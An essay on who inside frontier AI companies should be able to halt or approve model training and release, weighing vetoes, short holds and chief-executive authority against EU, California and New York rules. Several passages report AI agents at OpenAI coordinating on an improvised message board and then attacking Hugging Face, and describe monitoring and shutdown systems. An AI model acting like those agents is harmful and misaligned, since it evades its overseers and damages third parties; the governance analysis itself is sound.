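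In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' arrangements with those set out in the EU's code. It found that OpenAI assigns advice, approval and oversight to different people or bodies. At Anthropic, the board and the trust provide oversight, but the Responsible Scaling Officer both advises and shares in approval. The institute found no body at xAI assigned to support, monitor or oversee the management of severe risks.

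The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, in which seven experts graded nine companies, suggests that the newer frameworks had not fixed this. The institute reports that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership" at Google DeepMind. The reviewers also criticised Meta for giving its board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI for having no defined decision-making authority. They used evidence collected up to June 3, before xAI's latest framework took effect, but their criticism of xAI still applies.

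The grades reflect the reviewers' own judgement of what matters, and the institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It advises OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Releases would then need approval from both leadership and the group. It advises Google DeepMind to take more basic steps, establishing clear decision-making authority and appointing an executive risk officer.

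### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

Under Measure 4.2 of the code, as summarized by the Future of Life Institute, signatories base their go/no-go decisions on whether they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The measure covers development and use as well as release, so it is broader than Amazon's promise about deployment. But it restricts only the grounds for a decision, not who makes it, so a chief executive who decides alone can comply, provided the company has judged the risks acceptable.

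Commitment 8 deals more directly with who decides. Measure 8.1 requires companies to define, assign and document responsibility for systemic risk at every level. At least one member of the management body must support and monitor risk management, and a board committee or another suitable independent body must oversee it. Someone such as the head of internal audit must also give the board assurance that the company's procedures are adequate. Under Measure 8.2, people with these responsibilities should have enough staff, money, computing power and information. Under Measure 8.3, companies should have a healthy risk culture, in which people can challenge decisions without retaliation.

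A company could meet all these requirements and still let its chief executive decide alone after taking advice. It would need an executive to monitor the risks, a committee to oversee the work and an auditor to check it, but according to the institute's summary, none of them needs the power to stop a release. The code doesn't prevent a company from giving one of them the power to order a halt alone. Measure 8.2 would make that power more useful, since a safety officer without test results or computing time may not find the problem soon enough to act.

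Under the code, however, regulators may learn more than the public does. Signatories must record their main risk decisions and the reasons for them, keep the records for at least ten years and show them to the AI Office on request. These records, which are not public, may therefore name the body that Google DeepMind calls the "appropriate governance function".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow the framework. The law lets developers choose who makes these decisions. xAI (2025) stated in its previous framework that it complied with SB 53, and its current one still doesn't identify anyone who can approve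 or halt a release.

A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If Microsoft's framework gave a particular officer the power to halt training, and the chief executive ignored a halt, the breach would be fairly easy to show. If the framework said only "we will pause", a regulator would first have to establish that the company had found a risk it couldn't mitigate. SB 53 thus gives some legal force to any halt power that a company publishes, which also gives a cautious legal department a reason not to publish one.

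The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and would have barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Even the stronger June version would not have created a sole power to halt, because a senior employee can be responsible for compliance and still have no authority to stop a release that the chief executive has approved.

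Public authorities can also stop a model, whoever holds that power inside the company. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. Rivals may have some influence over such interventions. According to a source cited in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with officials before the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

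## The case for making it easier to stop than to proceed

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, a technical team would test models, a Safety Advisory Group would review the results and make recommendations, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. In *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) liked much of the document but thought it lacked veto points. He complained of a "symmetry here between decisions to proceed and decisions to halt". Leadership could make either decision alone and the board could reverse either, so the people who tested and reviewed a model could not be sure of stopping it.

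OpenAI's rules did favor caution in another way. OpenAI (2023) allowed a model to be released only if its risk was "medium" or lower once protections were in place, and developed further only if its risk was "high" or lower. But someone has to decide how risky a model is and whether the protections have helped enough, and a veto matters most when people disagree about that.

Mowshowitz proposed requiring joint approval from all four groups for a risky release, or for continuing development past a checkpoint. He also wanted each group to have an emergency button. He expected the groups to leave reasonable decisions to leadership, and to disagree at times without using their veto. A tester with mild doubts about a release would record them and sign, but would refuse if they thought the model could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI did not adopt the idea, and under the 2025 version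 leadership can still "approve or reject" the advisory group's recommendations.

The arguments from unequal harm and irreversibility for making it easier to stop would apply even if one careful person ran the company. The arguments from commercial pressure and knowledge are reasons not to leave the decision to that person alone.

### Unequal harm

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. A wrongful approval could cause a catastrophe, while a needless halt costs time and money.
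2. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which of these mistakes the company is about to make.
3. If one mistake is much more costly than another, it is worth making the cheap one more often to avoid the expensive one.

A company should therefore need stronger evidence to proceed than to stop. Suppose a wrongful approval would do 99 times as much damage as a needless halt. Proceeding is then the better choice only if the chance that the model is too dangerous is below 1 percent. A safety lead who puts the chance at 5 percent is right to oppose the release even though they expect it to go well.

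The first premise is the easiest to attack, because a needless halt can cause harm as well as delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should act against possible harms before anyone has shown them to be likely. Sunstein argues that in the relevant cases every option, including doing nothing, creates risks, so the principle forbids them all and gives no guidance. For example, a model that a company holds back might have found flaws in hospital software before criminals did.

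Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes this objection more precise for models whose weights a company could publish. If the company withholds them, other people look for a substitute, such as a stolen or foreign model. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take about 1.43 years, so withholding gives these attackers a head start of roughly four and a half months. Those figures are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that companies should publish. Less capable attackers, who could not have found a substitute, may gain the most from publication. Commey compares four release policies, from tightly controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and each is best under some assumptions.

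Defenders of the argument can accept that halting causes losses, as long as they are much smaller than the losses from a catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, illustrates the possible trade-off by modeling a company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make its AI more capable, and safety research. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development runs at full speed. In one of Gan's plans, the company puts all its computing power into safety research first, then develops its models along the original path, starting later. This cuts the risk to 8 percent even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and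 all of it over the first two.

Gan does not weigh the lost services against the lower risk, and the 75 percent is a judgement that many people would dispute. At a starting risk of 1 percent, the same delay would look much less attractive. The argument from unequal harm is therefore strong only for decisions that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. For a minor update to a customer-service model, the two mistakes may do about equal harm, and the company has little reason to make stopping easier.

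### Irreversibility

A company that delays a release can still go ahead later, but one that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. If the company is unsure how dangerous the model is and expects to learn more soon, waiting keeps both choices open. A better expected outcome on current evidence should therefore not be enough to justify proceeding.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one 1974 paper, and Claude Henry in another, studied land developments that nobody can undo. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains their result with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the forest may or may not contain very valuable genetic information. Analysts usually compare the value of the crops with the average of the forest's possible values. That undervalues waiting, because a government that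 waits can find out what the forest is worth and then choose.

The same reasoning applies to a company that could publish a model's weights now or test the model for six months first. Suppose publishing a safe model brings a benefit of 10 in each half-year. There is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it still brings 10 in the first half-year but does 70 of damage in the second. The tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous.

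| Choice today | If the model is safe (80 percent) | If it is dangerous (20 percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If the company could only publish now or never, it should publish now. But testing first is worth twice as much as publishing now, even though it gives up half a year of benefits, because the company avoids the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous. The OECD calls this gain of 4 from waiting "quasi-option value".

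*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this result holds even if the company is not averse to risk, because choosing after the uncertainty is resolved is, on average, at least as good as making the best single choice beforehand. Waiting can still be wrong if it gives up large enough benefits. If publishing brought 20 in the first half-year instead of 10, the average value of publishing now would rise to 14, and the company should not wait.

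The result in this example depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If the company could withdraw the model after six months and avoid all the damage, releasing now would be worth 18 and waiting would still be worth 8. A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access is closer to that position. But switching off a model does not undo what it has already done or helped someone do. OpenAI, for example, switched off an unreleased model only after it had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported. The argument is strongest for published weights, and for hosted models it depends on how quickly harm could follow release.

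Critics will probably question the assumption that the company learns something while it waits. If the six months of tests in the example reveal nothing, publishing afterwards has an average value of −6, so the company would never publish and waiting would be worth nothing. As Fisher puts it, postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting.

Gan makes the same point about AI, that extra time helps only if safety research uses it to reduce risk, and that nobody has measured how well it does so. In Gan's scenario, research must halve the most capable model's monthly risk of catastrophe almost six times to bring it below a fixed limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and a deadline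 meant to keep a rival from overtaking the company. A pause in training also leaves existing models in use, so their monthly risk continues.

Many halts only need to last until a test finishes or someone repairs a fault. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing in the summer of 2026 as its Astra model approached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections before the release. This shows that a company can use a pause to add safeguards and still release the model, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are sufficient. It also suggests that anyone with the power to halt should name the test or repair they are waiting for.

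How much the value of waiting matters is an empirical question. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which it justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. The same may be true of AI, where estimates of the possible damage vary enormously.

### Commercial pressure

According to the argument from commercial pressure, chief executives often won't demand strong evidence before a release or wait when more tests would help, even though nothing prevents them from doing so. They answer to investors, need revenue and want to stay ahead of rivals, all of which favour release. These pressures will sometimes decide close cases. If someone who doesn't face them must also agree to the release, or can halt it, the company's decisions should be closer to what the evidence supports.

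There is some evidence of the pressure. Fortune (2025) reported accusations that OpenAI had rushed products to market before they were fully safe to stay ahead of competitors, although accusations are weak evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) gives a more telling example. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to make the declaration, and it gave this as a reason for changing the policy. Pressure can thus distort the assessment of a model before anyone decides whether to release it, so a veto at the end may come too late.

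A critic could accept that chief executives lean towards release and still doubt that a veto would correct this. A safety officer may take the blame for a dangerous release but will rarely be blamed for blocking a useful one. The officer could therefore be as biased towards stopping as the chief executive is towards proceeding, and if both must approve a release, the more cautious of the two always decides.

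The limited record at OpenAI suggests that people with the power to halt do not always overuse it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. Its requests for more information had delayed other models. This looks like restraint, but the committee would also request few delays if it rarely heard about problems.

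### Knowledge of the danger

The people who test a model know which results were borderline and which tests they had no time to run. The summary that reaches the chief executive leaves out much of that detail. If testers can only advise, the final decision belongs to someone who knows less than they do. Mowshowitz gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. He believes a veto would have prevented the disaster.

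Akash, in *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, drew a similar conclusion and proposed that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the technical team each have a veto. If either thinks a model has an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, Akash considers that a good reason not to develop or release it, even if the chief executive believes it is safe.

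But the people who first see evidence of danger may not recognise it. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27 the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents later attacked Hugging Face. A veto would not have helped these employees, because they saw no reason to use one.

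Supporters can reply that the chief executive would have been even less likely to notice. Their case holds even if testers miss things, as long as testers are better placed than the chief executive. They could also argue that suspicious activity should have suspended the test until someone approved it again. The responders would then have had to explain why it was safe to continue, which is harder than seeing no need to stop.

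### Who should hold the veto

The arguments from pressure and knowledge favour different people. Outside directors are freer from commercial pressure than the staff, but they usually know much less about the model. The testers know the most, but they work for the chief executive.

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, prefer approval by the board. They suggest that Anthropic could require the board to sign off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level, which they think would be a relatively small burden and would make the company meaningfully more accountable. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which they were reviewing, the board had to approve a Risk Report only if the decision to go ahead rested partly on a comparison with rivals. A requirement based on capability would be harder to avoid, because the company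 could not escape it by justifying the release differently. The company might still be slow to admit that a model had reached the level, but it should be less tempted to delay than under its old policy, because a board vote is a much smaller burden than a pause.

A board's approval is a weak safeguard if the directors don't know what they are approving. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI's board could overrule leadership without having to fire the chief executive, but he asked how the company would keep directors informed and make them feel able to use that power. His concern is still reasonable. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are all part-time, had any dedicated staff. Every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit was supposed to oversee.

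Giving the veto to staff has a different weakness, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Akash's post. A chief executive who knows that the head of testing can block releases may fill the job with someone less cautious or less independent. The company might then be worse off than with an excellent adviser who could only persuade. Protecting the appointment, for example by requiring the board's consent, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

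Mowshowitz's four signatures partly address both concerns. The testers bring knowledge, the directors bring some independence, and if one group has a poor appointee, the other three can still refuse. But any of the four can also block a safe model.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that developers must learn to refuse releases, and that companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. When they wrote, Anthropic had just added stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a margin for error, and to help check whether models are approaching them.

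With thresholds set in advance, refusing a release would depend less on one employee's willingness to confront the chief executive. But Newman and colleagues would allow a model that exceeded a threshold if its developer had adequately reduced the risk, so somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

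## The case for leaving both decisions with the chief executive

A company could let one person judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, with the power both to approve work and to stop it. OpenAI's chief executive comes close to having this role, subject to the directors. One argument for the arrangement is that the person who makes both decisions has to answer for the results. Another is that a company that stops while its rivals carry on may make the world less safe, so it shouldn't be easy to overrule a chief executive who wants to continue.

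### One person who answers for the result

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both hospitals and criminals. Somebody has to weigh the benefit against the harm, and a safety officer is badly placed to do it because the job covers only the harm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that companies should seek the most risk reduction they can get "per unit of business pain". He thinks burdensome measures with little safety benefit take careful people away from better work and turn others against safety rules in general. Karnofsky was writing about what a policy should require, not who should decide, but the person who can most naturally make this comparison is someone responsible for both the business and its risks, which usually means the chief executive.

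Shared approval can also make it hard to tell who decided. Suppose a company requires four signatures, as Mowshowitz proposed for OpenAI, and the model it releases helps someone make a weapon. The tester had doubts but signed because the advisory group would look at the same results. The group signed because the tester had, the chief executive because the group had, and the directors because everyone else had. Each can defend their own signature, but nobody weighed the whole risk. A chief executive who will take all the blame has more reason to read the borderline results before approving a release.

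The same thing can happen when a safe model never ships. OpenAI has not published its reasons for denying its Safety Advisory Group the ability to "filibuster", but the clause makes sense as a defence against this. An adviser who says no takes a position that the chief executive can question and the board can later judge, but nobody could later show that an adviser who kept asking for more tests had been wrong. Because OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, advisers gain nothing by stalling and have to state their view in time if they want to influence a release.

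Whoever can overrule a decision in effect makes it. If the chief executive can lift the safety officer's halts, every model that ships is still the chief executive's choice. If the chief executive can't lift them, the officer prevails whenever the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer does not. A company therefore has to choose which of them makes the final decision, and it seems fair to choose the chief executive, who will take the blame.

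### Whether accountability needs both powers

It is fair to blame someone for a release only if they could have prevented it, and for a delay only if they could have ended it. A chief executive whose approval is necessary can prevent any release, even if someone else can also stop it. Suppose the safety officer has the sole power to halt but doesn't use it, and a model that the chief executive approved does great harm. The officer may deserve blame too, but the chief executive is as responsible as if they had held both powers. If the officer instead halts a model that was safe, it is clear that the officer must explain the delay.

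The chief executive is no longer responsible for delays the officer imposes, but is still responsible for every release. To be accountable for harm, the chief executive therefore must be able to refuse a release, but doesn't need to be able to override someone else's refusal.

The worry about stalling applies mainly to joint approval, because an officer with a sole halt power cannot block a release by saying nothing. The company can also require written reasons for any halt. The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is therefore a good argument against requiring a signature without a deadline, but a poor one against a halt that the officer must declare and defend. One drawback of dividing the powers is that a chief executive may read the results less closely if a safety officer is there to catch mistakes, though a second careful reader should usually make up for this.

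The point about overruling is weaker than it seems. A safety officer who can stop a release cannot make one happen, so the chief executive still makes the final decision on whether to start. Being able to overrule decisions is also not the same as making them all. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but in practice the directors can change only the decisions they hear about in time.

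The accountability argument also assumes that someone will hold the chief executive to account. Investors can, but many of them want releases. Any penalty would also come too late to undo the largest harms. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability under its framework only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The threat of dismissal may deter some recklessness, but a chief executive's personal losses are limited, however many people are hurt. Holding one person accountable works better for mistakes that a company can survive and learn from, such as a needless delay or a poor minor release.

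### Stopping while rivals continue

The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a company can't judge a halt only by what happens to its own models. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one company pauses to add protections while others continue without them, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

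A company that falls behind may also lose influence over its rivals. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down, and that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he also thinks developers now need to slow down.

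### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.2 still had a similar rule.

An exception at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's commitments had always been conditional in principle.

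Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment in February 2026. Amodei and Anthropic's board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved more demanding ones, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, but now begins with weaker ones and tightens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

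Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He writes that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to get companies to build protections quickly and to give governments tested practices they could later require.

Karnofsky's main objection to the old policy concerned future models. Most people took the policy to require Anthropic to protect its most capable models from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

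Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing by itself would alert the world. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and he thinks most outsiders would see a pause there as a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best way for a company to sound the alarm, but he thinks this depends too much on the evidence and politics at the time for a company to commit to it in advance.

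Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which caution makes more sense if everyone is cautious. Karnofsky, however, does not think of the race as a coordination problem, and he finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. If he is right, Anthropic will rarely get the assurances from rivals that would make it safe to wait.

### Whether costly triggers hide danger

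Like Anthropic, Karnofsky felt that the old policy's costly requirements distorted risk assessments by discouraging staff from declaring a threshold crossed.

Later events fit this claim, though only weakly. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, a declaration that did not trigger an automatic pause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A company that wanted to avoid the declaration could have waited for firmer evidence. But the announcement appeared in a filing for investors, and companies have legal reasons to warn investors of risks whatever their safety policies say.

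Disagreements about the threshold also continued after the pause commitment was removed. In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that the threshold requires. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

If serious consequences discourage people from reporting danger, they can do so even when no written rule requires them. Testers may hesitate to report a borderline result if they expect either the safety officer or the chief executive to halt the run. Karnofsky's claim is a reason not to attach a drastic, automatic consequence to a finding, but it doesn't show who should choose the consequence.

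### The critics' replies

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest change of policy to keeping the commitment. They reasoned that keeping it would have forced Anthropic either to fall behind or to use the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added.

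They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and defends the release will get less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing comparable reports. If the real problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

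Other critics had read the old policy as a binding promise. Mowshowitz collects their evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Hubinger has since replied that he was explaining where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but notes that it had always been able to revise the policy.

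These critics mostly did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz likewise would rather Anthropic drop the policy openly than silently later. He also objects that the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, whereas the old exception applied only if a rival had crossed one or was about to. He expects the company to use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead at almost any level of risk. He has promised to admit he was wrong if it ever accepts a long and costly pause. The six-week delay reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) probably doesn't qualify.

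The dispute illustrates the point about overruling. Anthropic's leaders had always held the decision to pause, even though the old policy seemed to leave it to a rule. They could change the rule, and they did so before it had forced a long pause.

### Delays that depend on rivals

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, set out in Appendix A of its policy, concern "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The current definition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is automating the research, with further acceleration likely.

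| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good overall |
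| Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which it could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promised delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

These promises closely fit the argument from competition, since Anthropic commits to waiting only where waiting is unlikely to give the lead to someone less careful. But the situation in the last row is probably the most common and may well be the most dangerous.

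The November announcement suggests that Anthropic may be close to having a highly capable model, although the company does not think its newest release has met the threshold. Neither promise to delay would apply unless Anthropic also had clear evidence that no rival was close, or strong evidence about the safeguards of every rival that was close. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement. It is free to continue if it remains unsure.

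The first promise also ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If a rival catches up halfway through a delay, Anthropic no longer has to wait, even if it still can't show that its model is safe.

### How long a halt lasts, and who should weigh it

The longer a halt lasts, the more ground a company loses to its rivals. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a careless rival. A three-day halt to check a test result would use up about 3 percent of that lead, while a six-month pause would put the company three months behind. Karnofsky was mainly worried about pauses that could last for years, so his reasoning is a weak argument for stopping a safety officer from holding up a release for a few days. But twelve week-long halts in a year would use up nearly the whole lead if they all delayed the same work.

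The argument from competition is stronger against a power to stop training than against a power to block releases. A company that holds back a finished model loses revenue, but its researchers can keep using the model and training the next one. Stopping a training run delays the next model directly.

Even when a halt would have serious downsides, it doesn't follow that the chief executive should decide. Anyone with a veto can take rivals into account. A safety officer might allow a release because blocking it would help a more reckless company, and a chief executive might block it despite that risk. Competition is a reason to leave the decision with the chief executive only if other people would give it too little weight. A safety officer might do that, perhaps because they know less about what rivals are doing. But a chief executive is likely to give it too much weight, because the company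 profits from the release and it is convenient to believe that a worse company would otherwise take the lead.

Anthropic's rules require the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as the chief executive, to approve a decision to go ahead that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals. A company could apply the same reasoning to stopping and require the board's agreement for any pause long enough to lose the lead, whether the chief executive or the safety officer orders it.

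## The case for short holds that others must extend

A short hold is a halt that lapses after a fixed time unless someone with wider authority extends it. A company could let many people stop work for a few days and reserve long pauses for its board. Because a mistaken short hold does little harm, the company can give this power to people it would not trust with a veto.

### An emergency button and a faster review

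Mowshowitz's proposal for OpenAI included something close to this. Besides its signature, each of the four groups would have an emergency button that stopped work at once, until people had properly considered the matter. A tester who saw something alarming between two checkpoints could press the button without waiting for the company to ask for a signature. The tester would also need less certainty, because refusing to sign means judging the model too dangerous, while pressing the button only requires thinking that somebody should look at it now. Mowshowitz didn't specify how long the consideration could take, who would carry it out or what would happen if it never finished, so it is unclear whether the button gives its holder a delay or a veto.

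OpenAI's fast-track clause deals with the same kind of emergency. It provides for an urgent review by the Safety Advisory Group, but sets no deadline and doesn't state who may request the review. Work continues during the review unless the chief executive intervenes. A faster review helps a chief executive who is willing to act and needs advice, but it doesn't help a tester who can't reach or persuade the chief executive.

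OpenAI has since built much of what an emergency button would need. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system goes down. Reaching that decision can take almost an hour, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying, and the teams on call then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If any one person on call could stop the job alone and review it afterwards, OpenAI could save most of the second half-hour.

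### One hold from start to finish

Suppose a company adopts a 72-hour hold. Its details could differ from those below, but any such rule has to settle the same points.

Anyone who works on a model may place a hold on its training, internal use or planned release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* likewise lets any worried member of staff trigger a first halt. Giving this power to many people makes sense because nobody knows in advance who will notice a warning sign. Withdrawing a model from customers can itself do harm, so the company might require two people to call for that.

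The caller writes a few sentences that name the danger and the test or repair that would settle the matter. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, offer a way to make such grounds precise by pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. A developer might decide, for example, that once a model passes a certain score on hacking tasks, its monitors must catch a certain share of simulated attacks. Campos and colleagues want a developer that can't reach the required protection to put development on hold until it can. A tester who sees a model pass the set hacking score, and finds that nobody has measured the monitors, would have good grounds for a hold.

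Grounds for a hold can also come from the company's own reasoning. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its Frontier Governance Framework, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer apply. An employee who sees one of those conditions arise could cite it to justify a hold. The company should also allow holds for dangers that nobody listed, since its procedures are most likely to miss those.

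Three days is long enough to rerun a test, read the logs or repair a faulty training task, but a laboratory study of whether a model helps people make weapons takes far longer. A hold can prompt such a study, but people with more authority must decide whether to keep the work paused until it is done.

During the hold, the team that wants to continue gathers the evidence, and the caller does not have to prove that the danger is real. OpenAI has already treated some uncertain cases this way, classing models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The team's job is much easier if it already has a written safety argument, because it then only has to show that the new finding doesn't undermine it. Without one, three days may not be enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they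 continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Campos and colleagues similarly want developers to model the risks, set the thresholds and predict the necessary safeguards before training, which leaves little except measurement and open-ended testing for later. Whether a short hold can work may therefore depend on preparation done months earlier.

The decision then goes to a panel, for example the chief executive, the safety officer and a director from the board's safety committee. Any two of them can end the hold or extend it to two weeks, but only the full board can extend it further.

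The company keeps the caller's note, the evidence, each vote and the reasons for it. OpenAI already documents the reports that reach its advisory group and the group's decisions and reasoning, so this would add little paperwork. The record should also include what the company later learns about the danger, because otherwise nobody could tell whether staff call too many holds or the panel lifts too many.

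### If the panel does not decide

By the third day, the chief executive wants to resume, the safety officer wants to extend the hold, and the director is on a long flight. Neither side has two votes, so the outcome depends on what happens by default.

| By hour 72 | If work resumes by default | If work stays stopped by default |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive votes to resume, officer to extend, director does not vote | Resumes | Stays stopped |
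| Only the chief executive votes, to resume | Resumes | Stays stopped |
| Only the officer votes, to extend | Resumes | Stays stopped |
| Officer and director vote to extend | Stays stopped | Stays stopped |
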